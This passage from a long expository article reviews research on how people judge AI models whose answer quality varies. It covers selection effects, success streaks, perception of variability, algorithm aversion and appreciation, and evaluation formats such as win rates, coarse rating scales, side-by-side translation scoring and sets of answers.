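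Two cases from one survey don't establish how common this is. Forecasters may also choose to be bold, whereas a model's answers vary partly because the software samples them. But in both forecasting and AI evaluation, counting only successes can mislead. Someone who judges a model by a collection of its most impressive answers knows how many of those it gave but not how many poor ones. Likewise, the bold forecasters' overall record looked bad only when the researchers counted the misses.

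A long run of successes can mislead in a similar way. In *Top performance and strategic opportunities*, Denrell summarizes a result he published with Chengwei Liu in 2012. When early success makes later success more likely, companies with moderately high performance can have greater expected skill than those with the highest and longest-lasting performance, because an unbroken record mostly shows that earlier successes helped produce later ones.

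AI agents could produce records like this, since a good choice at the start of a job can make every later step easier. Suppose one-third of agents have a success rate of 50%, one-third 70% and one-third 90%. In half of all jobs, each of ten steps succeeds or fails independently at the agent's usual rate. In the other half, the first step settles the result of all the others. If a judge watches one agent do one job without knowing which kind it is, the agent's expected success rate is

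- 76% after eight successful steps
- 85% after nine
- 76% after ten

Nine successes and one failure are better evidence than ten successes, because mixed results mean the steps must have been independent. Ten successes could all come from one lucky start. The log of a long, flawless run could therefore contain closer to one piece of evidence, though a judge who reads it may feel that it contains dozens.

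### When the top scorer is still the best choice

The top-scoring model is still the best bet if every model has the same number of independent answers and roughly the same spread, and quality varies according to a normal distribution. Under these conditions, shrinkage moves every average toward the middle by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. The top scorer's lead is probably exaggerated, though, an effect known as the winner's curse.

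The order can change if the models have different numbers of answers. With the standard deviations used earlier, a model with one answer 20 points above average has a predicted lead of 2 points. A model whose 25 answers average only 5 points above has a predicted lead of 3.7 points, so it is the better choice.

More answers also help when the spreads differ. The consistent model, which averages 65, has a 62% chance of beating the variable model, which averages 60, if the evaluator compares one answer from each. The chance rises to 94% if the evaluator compares averages of 25 answers each. The misleading signal in the table came from a single extreme score, and averaging many scores avoids that problem. Someone who plans to generate many drafts and keep the best may still prefer the variable model.

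Even when spreads are equal, the highest results can be poor evidence of skill if luck sometimes produces enormous gains. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), only the best performers survive each round of selection. The survivors' average skill can rise at first and then fall, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking. This can happen when luck has a long tail, meaning that extremely large gains are rare but not negligible. The most extreme results then depend almost entirely on luck. A 100-point scale limits this problem for AI answers, but it could arise if an evaluator scores agents by the money they make.

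### How people read an AI's track record

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) ran an online experiment with 900 participants to test whether people treat a record of successes differently when they believe an AI produced it. The researchers first asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and a group of people to predict whether stocks would rise or fall the next day, given five days of price movements. They also simulated dice rolls, counting a roll as a success if it exceeded a threshold. From these results they picked 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, that could be used for every source.

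Each participant saw all 24 sequences in random order. One group believed AI models had produced them, another believed people had, and a third believed they came from dice. For every sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next result being a success, and could earn a bonus for being right. The researchers excluded the fastest and slowest 5% of participants, as planned, which left 810.

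People were 61 percentage points more likely to rely on a human forecaster with a record of mostly successes than on one with the successes and failures reversed. The difference was 56 points for an AI and 30 points for dice. The effect was clearly smaller for dice than for the other two, but whether it differed between humans and AI is less certain. A simple comparison of the two groups found no significant difference, while a regression using every individual decision found one. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", and in this experiment the effect for AI was much closer to the effect for humans than to the effect for dice.

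The experiment also tested streaks by reversing the order of a sequence, so that the same number of successes came late instead of early. Late successes made people 14 points less likely to count on the dice, as if a failure were due, which is the gambler's fallacy. For AI and human forecasters, the average change was close to zero, although the regression found a small drop for AI. If each try is independent, the order of past results doesn't help predict the next one, so participants came closer to the right answer for the AI than for the dice.

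Participants may have been less accurate in what they inferred from success rates. Herold and colleagues did not assess whether these beliefs were accurate, but participants knew that the dice had a fixed, hidden threshold within each sequence, so they had good reason to pay attention to the dice's record. If all six thresholds were equally likely, six successes in eight rolls implied a 70% chance of another, and two successes implied a 30% chance. Predicting a stock's next move from five days of prices is probably close to guessing for people and AI alike, so a good record there should have counted for much less than the dice's record, but participants gave it about twice as much weight.

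In a second stage, people got feedback on their own performance, which the researchers made mostly good or mostly bad by selecting which ninth results to use. Participants then chose an AI or a person as the source of one more sequence. Among those who had seen AI sequences, 65% chose AI again after good feedback and 47% after bad feedback. Among those who had seen human sequences, 25% and 12% chose a human again. Good feedback made people more likely to keep their source, although this effect was significant only in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. The researchers had randomly assigned people to good or bad feedback, so it gave them no reason to stay or switch.

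These participants saw only labels of success and failure, so they never had to decide how good an answer was. A judge who reads full answers has much more information, including the reasoning and the kind of mistake, and may rely less on the count.

### From questions seen to questions not seen

A judge also has to guess how a model will do on questions it hasn't yet answered. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how people do this. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tests of subjects such as law, mathematics and reasoning.

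For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. Someone who sees a model solve a physics problem may expect it to manage elementary arithmetic but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later questions. BERT also predicted changes in belief better than larger and newer models did, which indicates that people generalize in fairly regular ways.

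These expectations affect how useful a model is, because people decide what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at the more basic single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model will give it only arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. The same user may assume the second model can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong. The more capable model does worse in practice because its abilities don't follow the pattern the user expects.

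The researchers then estimated how people would decide to use several real models after seeing a few answers. Larger models performed better when mistakes did little harm, but more capable models such as GPT-4 could perform worse when mistakes were serious, because a few good answers made people overconfident about what else those models could do. This finding relied on predicted beliefs rather than actual use, and the models are now several generations old.

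Models are still uneven. When the best models failed in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, they usually failed just one of four close variants. People would almost certainly expect a model that gets one variant right to get the others right too. The few answers a judge sees can therefore mislead in two ways. They may be unusually good for their prompts, and the prompts may be unusually easy for the model.

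### Judging spread from a few answers

It is harder to judge how consistent a model is, because a small sample usually doesn't show how much its answers vary. The erratic model from the second section fails one time in ten, so a judge who reads three of its answers has a 73% chance of seeing only 70s. That chance is 35% with ten answers and 4% with 30.

People don't seem to correct for this. In *Learning Variability from Experience*, Konovalova and Le Mens (2018) had 303 people watch numbered balls come out of two bags, five from one and 50 from the other. The computer drew both samples from the same distribution, with numbers between 2 and 9, and showed each number for 0.6 seconds. Participants then chose the bag they thought was more variable, and their bonus depended on the difference between two new balls from that bag. Sixty-one percent chose the bag with the larger sample, and 70% favored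 it when they used a slider to indicate which bag had the greater variety of numbers. Answers to a third question, about which bag would produce two numbers closer together, were indistinguishable from chance.

The samples themselves partly explain this. For 57% of participants, the larger sample was more variable than the small one, even after the standard correction for small samples. Of these participants, 68% chose the larger sample for the bonus, compared with 52% of those whose larger sample was less variable. People were therefore responding to the numbers they saw, but they didn't account for how five numbers tend to understate the variability of the bag.

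Konovalova and Le Mens also analyzed a Dutch survey that asked people about ten characteristics, such as income, stress and number of friends. In 92% of cases, the respondent's own social circle varied less than the country did. Respondents underestimated the variation in the country in 61% of cases. They had other sources of information, such as the news, which may explain why their estimates were better than their social circles alone would suggest.

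If judges infer a model's consistency from the answers they have seen, a new model will tend to seem more consistent than a familiar one. Someone who has used a model for months has probably seen its worst answers, while their first few tries of its replacement may all produce good answers. A fair comparison of consistency needs the same number of answers from each model, preferably a large number.

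Judges may also disagree about what consistency is. Konovalova and Pachur (2021), in *The intuitive conceptualization and perception of variance*, asked 202 people what the variance of a set of numbers meant to them. About 25% described the differences between pairs of numbers, 20% described distance from the average, 20% described variety (how many different values there are) and 15% described the range from lowest to highest. Only distance from the average is close to the statistical definition. In later experiments, people's judgments followed the statistical variance but also depended on the variety and range of the numbers.

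Judges with different ideas of consistency can reach different verdicts on the same model. The gap between a model's best and worst answers tends to grow with the number of answers, even if the model stays the same. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap averages about 35 points for five answers and about 67 for 50. Variety in style could also mislead judges. A model that explains something correctly in five very different styles may seem inconsistent, while one that repeats the same plausible mistake in nearly the same words may seem dependable.

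## How people weigh consistency against occasional excellence

A judge who has noticed that one model is consistent and another is erratic still has to decide which is better. Research on this choice looks contradictory. In some experiments people overlook variability, in others they prefer an erratic forecaster to a steady one, and in others they abandon a good forecaster after seeing its mistakes. Nearly all of this work concerns athletes, human forecasters and statistical formulas, so its implications for AI answers are mostly predictions.

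### Explaining extreme results by averages

A model whose answers vary widely can write more outstanding answers than a consistent model with the same average quality. Similarly, if two running clubs have the same average time, the club whose times vary more will probably hold most of the records and also have most of the slowest runs.

In *Distribution Neglect in Performance Evaluations*, Awtrey and colleagues (2021) tested whether people think of differences in spread. In their first study, 553 people considered two groups with the same average race time but different spreads. Explanations based on a difference in averages far outnumbered those based on a difference in spread. The researchers call this distribution neglect.

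Someone who hears that a model wrote the five best essays in a test could easily make the same mistake and conclude that it writes better essays on average. Asking how many of the five worst essays it wrote would help to distinguish a higher average from a wider spread. Although people may overlook spread when explaining a result, it can matter a great deal to them when choosing which forecaster to rely on.

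### Why the first error hurts most

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, reported nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before, which they call diminishing sensitivity to error. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and by 12.

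Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, describes the idea with a penalty function. If e is the distance between a forecast and the actual outcome, the penalty a person feels is

P(e) = eᵅ

When α is 1, every unit of error hurts equally. When α is 2, large errors hurt disproportionately, as in the squared-error rule that statisticians often use to fit models. When α is between 0 and 1, each additional unit of error hurts less than the one before. As α approaches 0, the penalty becomes the same for every imperfect forecast. Dietvorst uses this formula as an illustration and doesn't claim that people's feelings follow it exactly.

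Suppose a steady forecaster is always off by 4, while an erratic one is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half.

| α | Steady forecaster's average penalty | Erratic forecaster's average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 50 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The steady forecaster has the smaller average error, but anyone with an α below about 0.76 would prefer the erratic one. If the two had the same average error, anyone with diminishing sensitivity would prefer the erratic forecaster, because its perfect forecasts would lower the penalty more than its large misses would raise it.

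Dietvorst suggests several reasons for diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error. People may struggle to tell an error of 20 from an error of 22. They may remember forecasts only as right, close or way off. They may care about beating other forecasters, which usually requires a nearly perfect forecast. They may also have learned from contests that only the winner gets a prize. His experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations.

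### Evidence from people's own predictions

People's predictions can reveal how they feel about errors. In one of Dietvorst's 16 studies, 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, from zero to five, and predicted the number on the next flower. The average, 3.2, was the best prediction for keeping squared error low, and the median, 4, was the best for keeping average error low. But 68% of people answered within half a petal of 5, the most common number.

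Other distributions produced similar results. When people predicted the next rating of a phone charger, 63% chose a number within half a star of the most common rating. In a survey of how often office workers bought lunch, the most common answers were zero and five days a week. The average was 2.4 days, but 61% of people predicted a number within half a day of zero or five.

This probably wasn't because people found averages confusing. In the lunch study, 70% of those who answered three arithmetic questions correctly predicted near one of the common values, compared with a third of the 15 people who got all three wrong. In another study, people chose among three models for the flowers, one predicting the average, one the median and one the most common value. The average was chosen by 13% and the most common value by 61%.

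Dietvorst also asked people directly how happy they would be with errors of different sizes, on a nine-point scale. For the flowers, the first petal of error reduced happiness by 2.3 points, and no later petal reduced it by more than 0.95. For a die roll, the first unit of error reduced it by 5.25 points, and no later unit by more than 0.2. The die result is less surprising, since someone who bets on a 1 has no reason to be happier with a 2 than with a 6.

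Participants in the die and flower studies also differed considerably from one another. In the die study, about half reported only one drop in happiness, nearly always at the first unit of error. In the flower study, 28% reported only one drop, and most of the rest kept distinguishing between small and large errors.

### Choosing between forecasters

Dietvorst then had participants watch two statistical models make the same nine predictions and pick one to make a further prediction that determined their bonus. One model was perfect eight times and off by 9 once. The other was off by 1 eight times and off by 8 once, which gave it the lower squared error. Dietvorst set the payments so that both models would earn the same on average, and 87% of 505 participants chose the one that was usually perfect.

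In a second experiment, the payment rule penalized squared error. 87% of people still chose the model that would have earned them less on average, about $1.01 compared with $1.07 for the other model.

These two results establish that people don't judge forecasters by squared error, but they are weaker evidence for diminishing sensitivity. In both experiments the popular model also had the smaller average error, 1.0 against 1.8 in the first and 2.3 against 3.2 in the second. It was also closer to the truth on more of the predictions, eight of nine in the first experiment and six in the second, with one tie. Someone who compared the two models on each prediction and counted how often each was closer would have made the same choice.

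Another experiment held the average error constant. For 20 rounds, people predicted the output of a "number machine" from three inputs and compared their own guesses with a model's. One group's model was always off by 1, while the other group's was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the rest. Relying on either model would earn an average of 90 cents. Participants' own guesses were off by 1.77 on average, yet only 36% of those shown the steady model chose to rely on it instead of themselves, compared with 51% for the erratic one. In a follow-up study, people choosing between two models also preferred the one built with diminishing sensitivity.

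However, people don't always prefer a model that is occasionally perfect. Dietvorst compared a model that was always off by 1 with one that, in ten tries, was perfect twice, off by 4 four times and off by 8 four times. The payments again favored neither, and 92% of 504 participants chose the steady model. Under the penalty formula, preferring the other model would have required an α below 0.13. Most people therefore weren't counting only perfect answers, though they could still have been counting how often each model was closer, since the steady model was closer eight times out of ten.

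### Why uncertainty favors erratic forecasters

Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes experiments in which people chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best available strategy. As outcomes became more random, fewer of the algorithm's forecasts could be perfect. Randomness hurts human forecasts too, but people became more likely to choose their own, even when they recognized that the algorithm was more accurate on average.

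Diminishing sensitivity helps explain this. With an α of 0.5, being off by 1 instead of 2 reduces the penalty by 0.41, while being off by 11 instead of 12 reduces it by only 0.15. So an algorithm's one-unit advantage feels about a third as large when everyone's errors are large, and the chance of a lucky perfect forecast becomes more attractive.

People may also believe that humans are more likely than algorithms to get lucky. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that human forecasters are a little worse on average, "but they could do anything." According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, he and Bharti concluded that better technology alone won't persuade people to use algorithms in uncertain areas, because some of the uncertainty can't be removed.

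A preference for occasional excellence is sometimes reasonable. Girotra and colleagues' argument about idea generation applies to anyone who can produce many drafts and recognize the best one. A forecaster's client usually can't do this, because nobody can tell which forecast is best until the outcome is known.

### Losing confidence in an algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often don't forgive a good algorithm for making errors, which suggests that they aren't simply tolerant of errors. In three of the paper's five studies, participants and a statistical model both predicted how well business school students had done, using information from the students' applications. Before choosing whose forecasts would determine their bonus, each participant saw past forecasts from the model, a human, both or neither.

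The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. Human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them, across the five studies, saw it do better overall.

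Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares ratings from people who saw no forecasts with ratings from people who saw only that forecaster's forecasts.

| Task and human forecaster | Model: unseen | Model: seen | Human: unseen | Human: seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, the participant | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airline passengers, the participant | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
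| Students, another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Seeing the model's errors reduced participants' confidence in it in every row. Seeing the human's larger errors clearly reduced confidence in the human only when that human was someone else. That drop was 0.32 points, not far below the model's 0.44. Some of the difference in how participants judged people and algorithms in these studies may therefore reflect a difference in how they judged themselves and everyone else. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts than when it was their own, although these results come from separate experiments.

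People's confidence in the model also had more room to drop, because it started out higher than their confidence in the human. After seeing the model's forecasts, they were about as confident in it as in the human. But most people with equal confidence in both chose the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that most people will choose a model only when they are more confident in it than in the human.

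### Trusting an algorithm before seeing its errors

People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes may trust it more than they trust a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise the guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from participants in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged earlier participants' guesses.

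The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The average was 0.45 for advice labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 for advice labeled as other people's. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 pounds would have moved to about 156 with the algorithm's advice and 154 with other people's. Moving halfway is usually best when the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, so people moved too little even for the algorithm. In this case they should have moved much further, since the correct answer was 164 pounds.

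Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and predicted romantic attraction. It was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied less on the algorithm than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

This conflicts less with the 2015 study than the two titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in that study who had seen no forecasts chose the algorithm more often than the human. Aversion appeared after people saw errors, and the people who got advice about the photograph saw no errors.

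### Noticing that a system is random

An erratic system can also lead people to make worse predictions without seeming less predictable to them. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure how well people feel they can predict what a system will do. The score is the average of their ratings of six statements, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

The statements cover three parts of predictability. Some are about whether the person has seen enough of the system's responses to know how it behaves. Others are about whether the system follows a consistent pattern and whether the reasons for its decisions are clear. The rest are directly about whether its behavior is predictable. The distinction matters for AI models because more experience can teach a user more about a model but can't remove the randomness in its answers.

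The researchers first checked the questionnaire with 200 people and a system that classified shapes. They then ran a study with another 200 people and a system that classified the sentiment of texts, varying how random the system was and whether it explained its decisions. More randomness made people worse at predicting the system's responses but didn't lower their ratings of its predictability. Explanations changed those ratings but didn't change how accurately people predicted the responses.

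People who felt better able to predict the system did tend to predict it more accurately, so the ratings carried some information. But they did not reflect the change that matters most here. A user who calls a model predictable may be describing how familiar it feels. The study used a classifier with simple outputs. With a chatbot, randomness may be easier to notice when it gives opposite advice on two occasions, or harder when every answer is worded differently anyway.

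Some people also like a little unpredictability. In interviews for the questionnaire, one participant compared AI systems to good computer-controlled drivers in a racing game and wanted them to be "just unpredictable enough". That preference could be reasonable for a game or a story but poor for tax advice.

### Whether the findings conflict

The experiments differed in what people knew about spread, whether a perfect score was possible and how much a large miss cost.

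| Task | What people saw | Perfect score possible? | Cost of a large miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing race times | Two groups with different spreads | No | None, since people only explained the results | Most explanations cited averages |
| Relying on a model or oneself | 20 predictions | Yes | 10 cents per unit | More people used the erratic model |
| Always close or sometimes perfect | Ten predictions | Yes | 5 cents more than a small miss | 92% chose the steady model |
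| Predicting students' success | 15 predictions or none | Yes | The same as any miss of more than 5 percentiles | Seeing the model's errors reduced its use |
| Guessing a weight | No past performance | Yes | A lost chance at a $10 prize | People followed the "algorithm" more |

People can choose the more erratic option without considering spread. In the race task, they had to realize that a difference in spread could explain the results. When choosing between a model and themselves, they only had to notice that one model was exactly right half the time and the other never was. People who seem to prefer variability may often be drawn to exactly right answers instead. This is consistent with their rejection of the sometimes-perfect model once it was rarely exactly right and its errors were large.

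A forecast can't be better than exactly right, which helps explain this. When two forecasters have the same average error, the one with the greater spread often has more forecasts close to perfect. But a runner can always go faster, so people looking at a list of race times have no obvious point at which to stop distinguishing between them.

Diminishing sensitivity also explains part of algorithm aversion. A model that makes only moderate errors is still wrong nearly every time, so people who watch it see a long series of failures. Its advantage over people also feels smaller than it is. In the larger airline study, the human's average error was 90% higher than the model's. With an α of 0.5, the penalty for a 90% larger error would be only 38% higher.

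But diminishing sensitivity can't explain everything. In the first study of business school students, forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1 each, and the average bonuses imply that the model achieved this 17.8% of the time and people 13.8%. A participant who wanted the best chance of a nearly perfect forecast should still have chosen the model. To explain why many didn't, we have to assume that they believed humans could do better than they had so far, were attached to their own judgment, or held machines to a harsher standard. Diminishing sensitivity also doesn't explain why people found identical advice about a man's weight more persuasive when it was said to come from an "algorithm".

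The most plausible account is that people start with high expectations of an algorithm, lower them when they see it err, and choose largely by how often each option seems to be right. Variation in quality affects the choice mainly through the successes and errors that people notice.

### Predictions for judges of AI answers

No experiment described here asked people to choose between two language models after reading several answers from each, so the following are predictions.

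Algorithm aversion should matter little when judges compare two AI models, because both are machines. It could matter when they compare an AI's answer with a person's and know which is which, but the 2015 results may not fully apply even then. Participants in 2015 were judging a statistical formula, while people in Herold and colleagues' experiment treated an AI's track record more like a human's than like a series of dice rolls.

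Code and mathematics come closest to the forecasting experiments, because a program can pass every test and a proof can be correct. Judges who read several answers from each model will probably favor the model that is completely right more often, and distinguish too little between a program with a small bug and one that deletes a user's files. That would do no harm if every failure were equally serious. When some failures are worse than others, a judge's preference may depend on what the judge stands to lose. Dietvorst notes that people tend to be cautious about losing money even though they take risks to be right, so a manager who has to pay for the deleted files may prefer the steadier model more strongly than a hired judge would.

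Essays and advice have no perfect score, so judges need some other standard to measure against, and the standard they choose could decide which model they prefer. For example, they might compare a steady model that always scores 65 with an erratic one that scores 70 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, penalizing each answer according to how far it falls short of their standard.

| Standard | Steady model's shortfall | Erratic model's shortfall | Judges who prefer the erratic model |
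|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal answer worth 100 | 35 | 30, or 100 one time in ten | Those with α below 0.45 |
| The best answer they have seen, worth 70 | 5 | 0, or 70 one time in ten | Those with α below 0.87 |

With an α of 0.5, the models are nearly tied if judges compare each answer with an ideal one. If judges compare it with the best answer they have seen, the steady model's penalty is 2.7 times the erratic model's. So once judges have read an answer that scores 70, they may see every 65 as a failure.

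The second row also connects these preferences to the win rate. As α approaches 0, the erratic model's average penalty approaches 0.1, the share of comparisons it loses to the steady model. At an α of 1, the penalties follow the average scores. A person with moderately diminishing sensitivity would give a disastrous answer more weight than one lost vote but less than the full penalty it receives at an α of 1.

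Judges can only penalize the errors they notice. If a steady model opens every answer with an irrelevant compliment, the judge sees it each time. But a judge without medical training may not notice when an erratic model that usually writes well occasionally gives the wrong dose of a medicine in the same confident tone. The judge would probably trust the steady model less, even though the erratic one is more dangerous. Having an expert check the facts before judges compare the answers would reduce this problem.

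How often a judge expects to use a model may also matter. Dietvorst studied single predictions and suggests that people might treat errors differently when setting a policy for many predictions at once. Someone who wants one good poem can reasonably take a chance on the erratic model, but if the model had to answer 10,000 customers, it would fail completely about 1,000 times. A person choosing a model for that job may find the erratic one much less appealing after seeing the expected number of failures.

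## Choosing what judges see and what they are asked

An evaluator can decide how many answers judges see and what to ask them, but can't stop them from overlooking variation in quality or giving small errors too much weight. There are four main formats.

| Format | What the judge sees | What the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | One answer from each model | Which answer is better |
| Individual scores | Any number of answers | A score for each answer |
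| Sets | Several answers from each model | Which set is better |
| Probability | Several answers from each model | The chance that one model is better |

A single pair of answers is the easiest format to judge, but the resulting win rate can favor the model whose answers are worse on average. The other formats collect more information, but each can also give a wrong result.

### Individual scores and coarse scales

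With individual scores, an evaluator can calculate a model's average score, its lowest score, or the share of its answers that are good enough to use. Comparing every score of one model with every score of the other also gives a win rate. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), raters saw four images for each prompt and marked the ones that followed it. Marks like these show how often a single image succeeds, how often at least one of the four does, and how often all four do.

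But coarse scales can put two models in the wrong order. Suppose judges round quality up to the next whole number on a five-point scale. One model's two answers are both worth 2.1, so each gets a 3 and the average rating is 3. Another model's answers are worth 2.0 and 3.0, so they get a 2 and a 3, and the average rating is 2.5. The second model has the lower average rating, even though its answers are better on average (2.5 versus 2.1).

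Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky analyze this problem in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. If r is the amount that rounding adds to an answer's score, then

average rating = average quality + average r

Rounding reverses the order when it favors the worse model by more than the gap in quality. In the example, it adds 0.9 to the first model's average and nothing to the second's, while the gap is 0.4. Rounding to the nearest whole number can also reverse the order. Answers worth 2.6 and 2.6 would average 3 after rounding, while answers worth 2.4 and 3.4 would average 2.5.

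A reversal of this kind can happen only when the true averages are less than one step apart, but each step of a five-point scale covers 20 points of a 100-point scale. The distortion can be largest for a consistent model, because its answers may all round in the same direction. When a model's answers are spread over several steps, the rounding errors tend to cancel out.

A finer scale makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't make judges use the scale the same way. Suppose one judge gives model A a 90 and model B a 60, and two others each give A a 50 and B a 60. A has the higher average, 63 to 60, although two of the three judges prefer B. The first judge may care more about the difference or may just use more of the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing every judge an example of the best and worst possible answers, so that the ends of the scale mean the same thing to everyone.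 They think this can work for translation but not for stories, because excellent stories can be too different from one another.

When scores are unreliable, their order may still be useful. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) examined 480 answers that a small automated judge had scored from 0 to 1. The judge gave 61% of them exactly 0.85. When it gave two answers different scores, a stronger model agreed 74% of the time about which was better. Sood concludes that evaluators should use such a judge mainly to compare answers, but adds that comparisons alone aren't enough for safety thresholds or for weighing costs against benefits.

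### Scoring answers side by side

Judges can see answers side by side and still score each one separately. The best human evidence on this comes from translation, where professionals mark the errors in each text. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same translators evaluate the same texts in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and saying which of two translations was better. Three translators evaluated each text.

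| | One at a time | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | Baseline | About 20% more | About 60% less |

The agreement figures measure how often translators agreed about which translation was better, from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement improved when translators saw both versions but was still modest.

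Showing the two translations side by side most clearly helped translators judge them fairly against each other. When the same error appeared in both Chinese-to-English versions, translators marked it consistently 68% of the time if they saw the versions side by side, but only 27% of the time if they saw one at a time. Inconsistent marking makes one system look better than another that made the same mistake, which probably explains why there were fewer ties when translators saw one version at a time.

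Side-by-side viewing also changed which errors translators found. In the Chinese-to-English texts, they marked more major accuracy errors (3,027, up from 2,120) but fewer errors overall (9,779, down from 13,275). More than half of the overall drop came from fewer complaints about style. In the English-to-German texts, the number of major accuracy errors hardly changed. The translators had done the one-at-a-time work a year earlier, so experience may account for some of these differences.

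In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested how many translations to show at once. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations from nine AI systems and a human, then scored each from 0 to 100 in steps of five, with written descriptions of what the scores meant. Showing three translations per screen worked best overall. The time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54, and the average gap between two translators' scores for the same text fell from 20 points to 17. Translators who scored the same text twice were no more consistent with themselves than before.

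Scores can depend on whether judges see answers together or one at a time. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, all ten average scores were higher with three translations per screen than with one, by between 1.6 and 6.5 points, and the human translator moved from fifth place to third. An evaluator therefore shouldn't compare scores from different layouts. Within a shared screen, a stronger neighbor lowered a translation's score by only about half a point on average.

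Translators also marked fewer errors per passage when they saw three versions (1.5 compared with 1.9). *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found a similar trade-off among automated judges. Gemini 3 Flash ranked translations more accurately when it saw two side by side, but the share of known errors it found fell from 39% to 33%. Side-by-side viewing seems better for ranking answers than for listing their errors, so an evaluator who mainly wants to count failures may do better to have judges check one answer at a time.

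Large evaluations are already starting to use this format. WMT (2026), the annual machine translation conference, announced it would use Zouhar and colleagues' method for this year's human evaluation. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the published results contain 102,060 items from 48 systems.

### Showing several answers from each model

The translation studies showed judges one answer per system, so they measured how well people judge individual answers but not how well they judge a model whose answers vary. To see that variation, judges need several answers from the same model to the same prompt.

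For years, researchers have had people compare sets of images from different models. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's image generator Imagen, describes a test in which raters saw eight random images from each of two models. They chose which set had better images and which matched the prompt better, or said they had no preference. A person can take in 16 images almost at a glance, but reading 16 essays could take an hour or more.

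*Beyond One Output* tested two ways of displaying many short texts. People saw descriptions of fantasy monsters and places either as a plain list or as a graph that merged the wording the texts shared. They were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more varied. On questions about details, they were more accurate with the list, by 6 points for one set of 20 texts and 10 points for two sets. Even so, one participant complained that the list made you "remember what you read 20 lines ago".

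*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that showing people several responses to the same question had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable they thought a system was. Participants checked the responses against one another but did not always treat disagreement as a bad sign. That could be reasonable when the question asks for personal advice, since different suggestions may all be good. But if a question has one right answer, at least one of the conflicting responses must be wrong.

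A vote between sets can also favor the wrong model even when judges make no mistakes. Suppose 100 judges each read five answers from the steady model and five from the erratic one, and always choose the set with the higher average. A judge who sees no failures prefers the erratic model, while one who sees at least one failure prefers the steady model. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about 59 judges choose the erratic model despite its lower average. With seven answers in each set, about 48 would choose it, so the winner depends on how many answers the evaluator shows.

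### Asking for a probability

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking judges how likely it is that one system is better. They treat a text generator as what economists call a lottery, a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Comparing two generators is then like choosing between two investments, except that nobody can list all the texts a generator might produce. They warn that a system that sometimes fails catastrophically can win more than half of its comparisons and still be the one people like less.

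They call their method system-level probabilistic assessment. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator recruits judges who resemble the people whose preferences matter, draws several prompts, and gives each judge one answer per prompt from each system.
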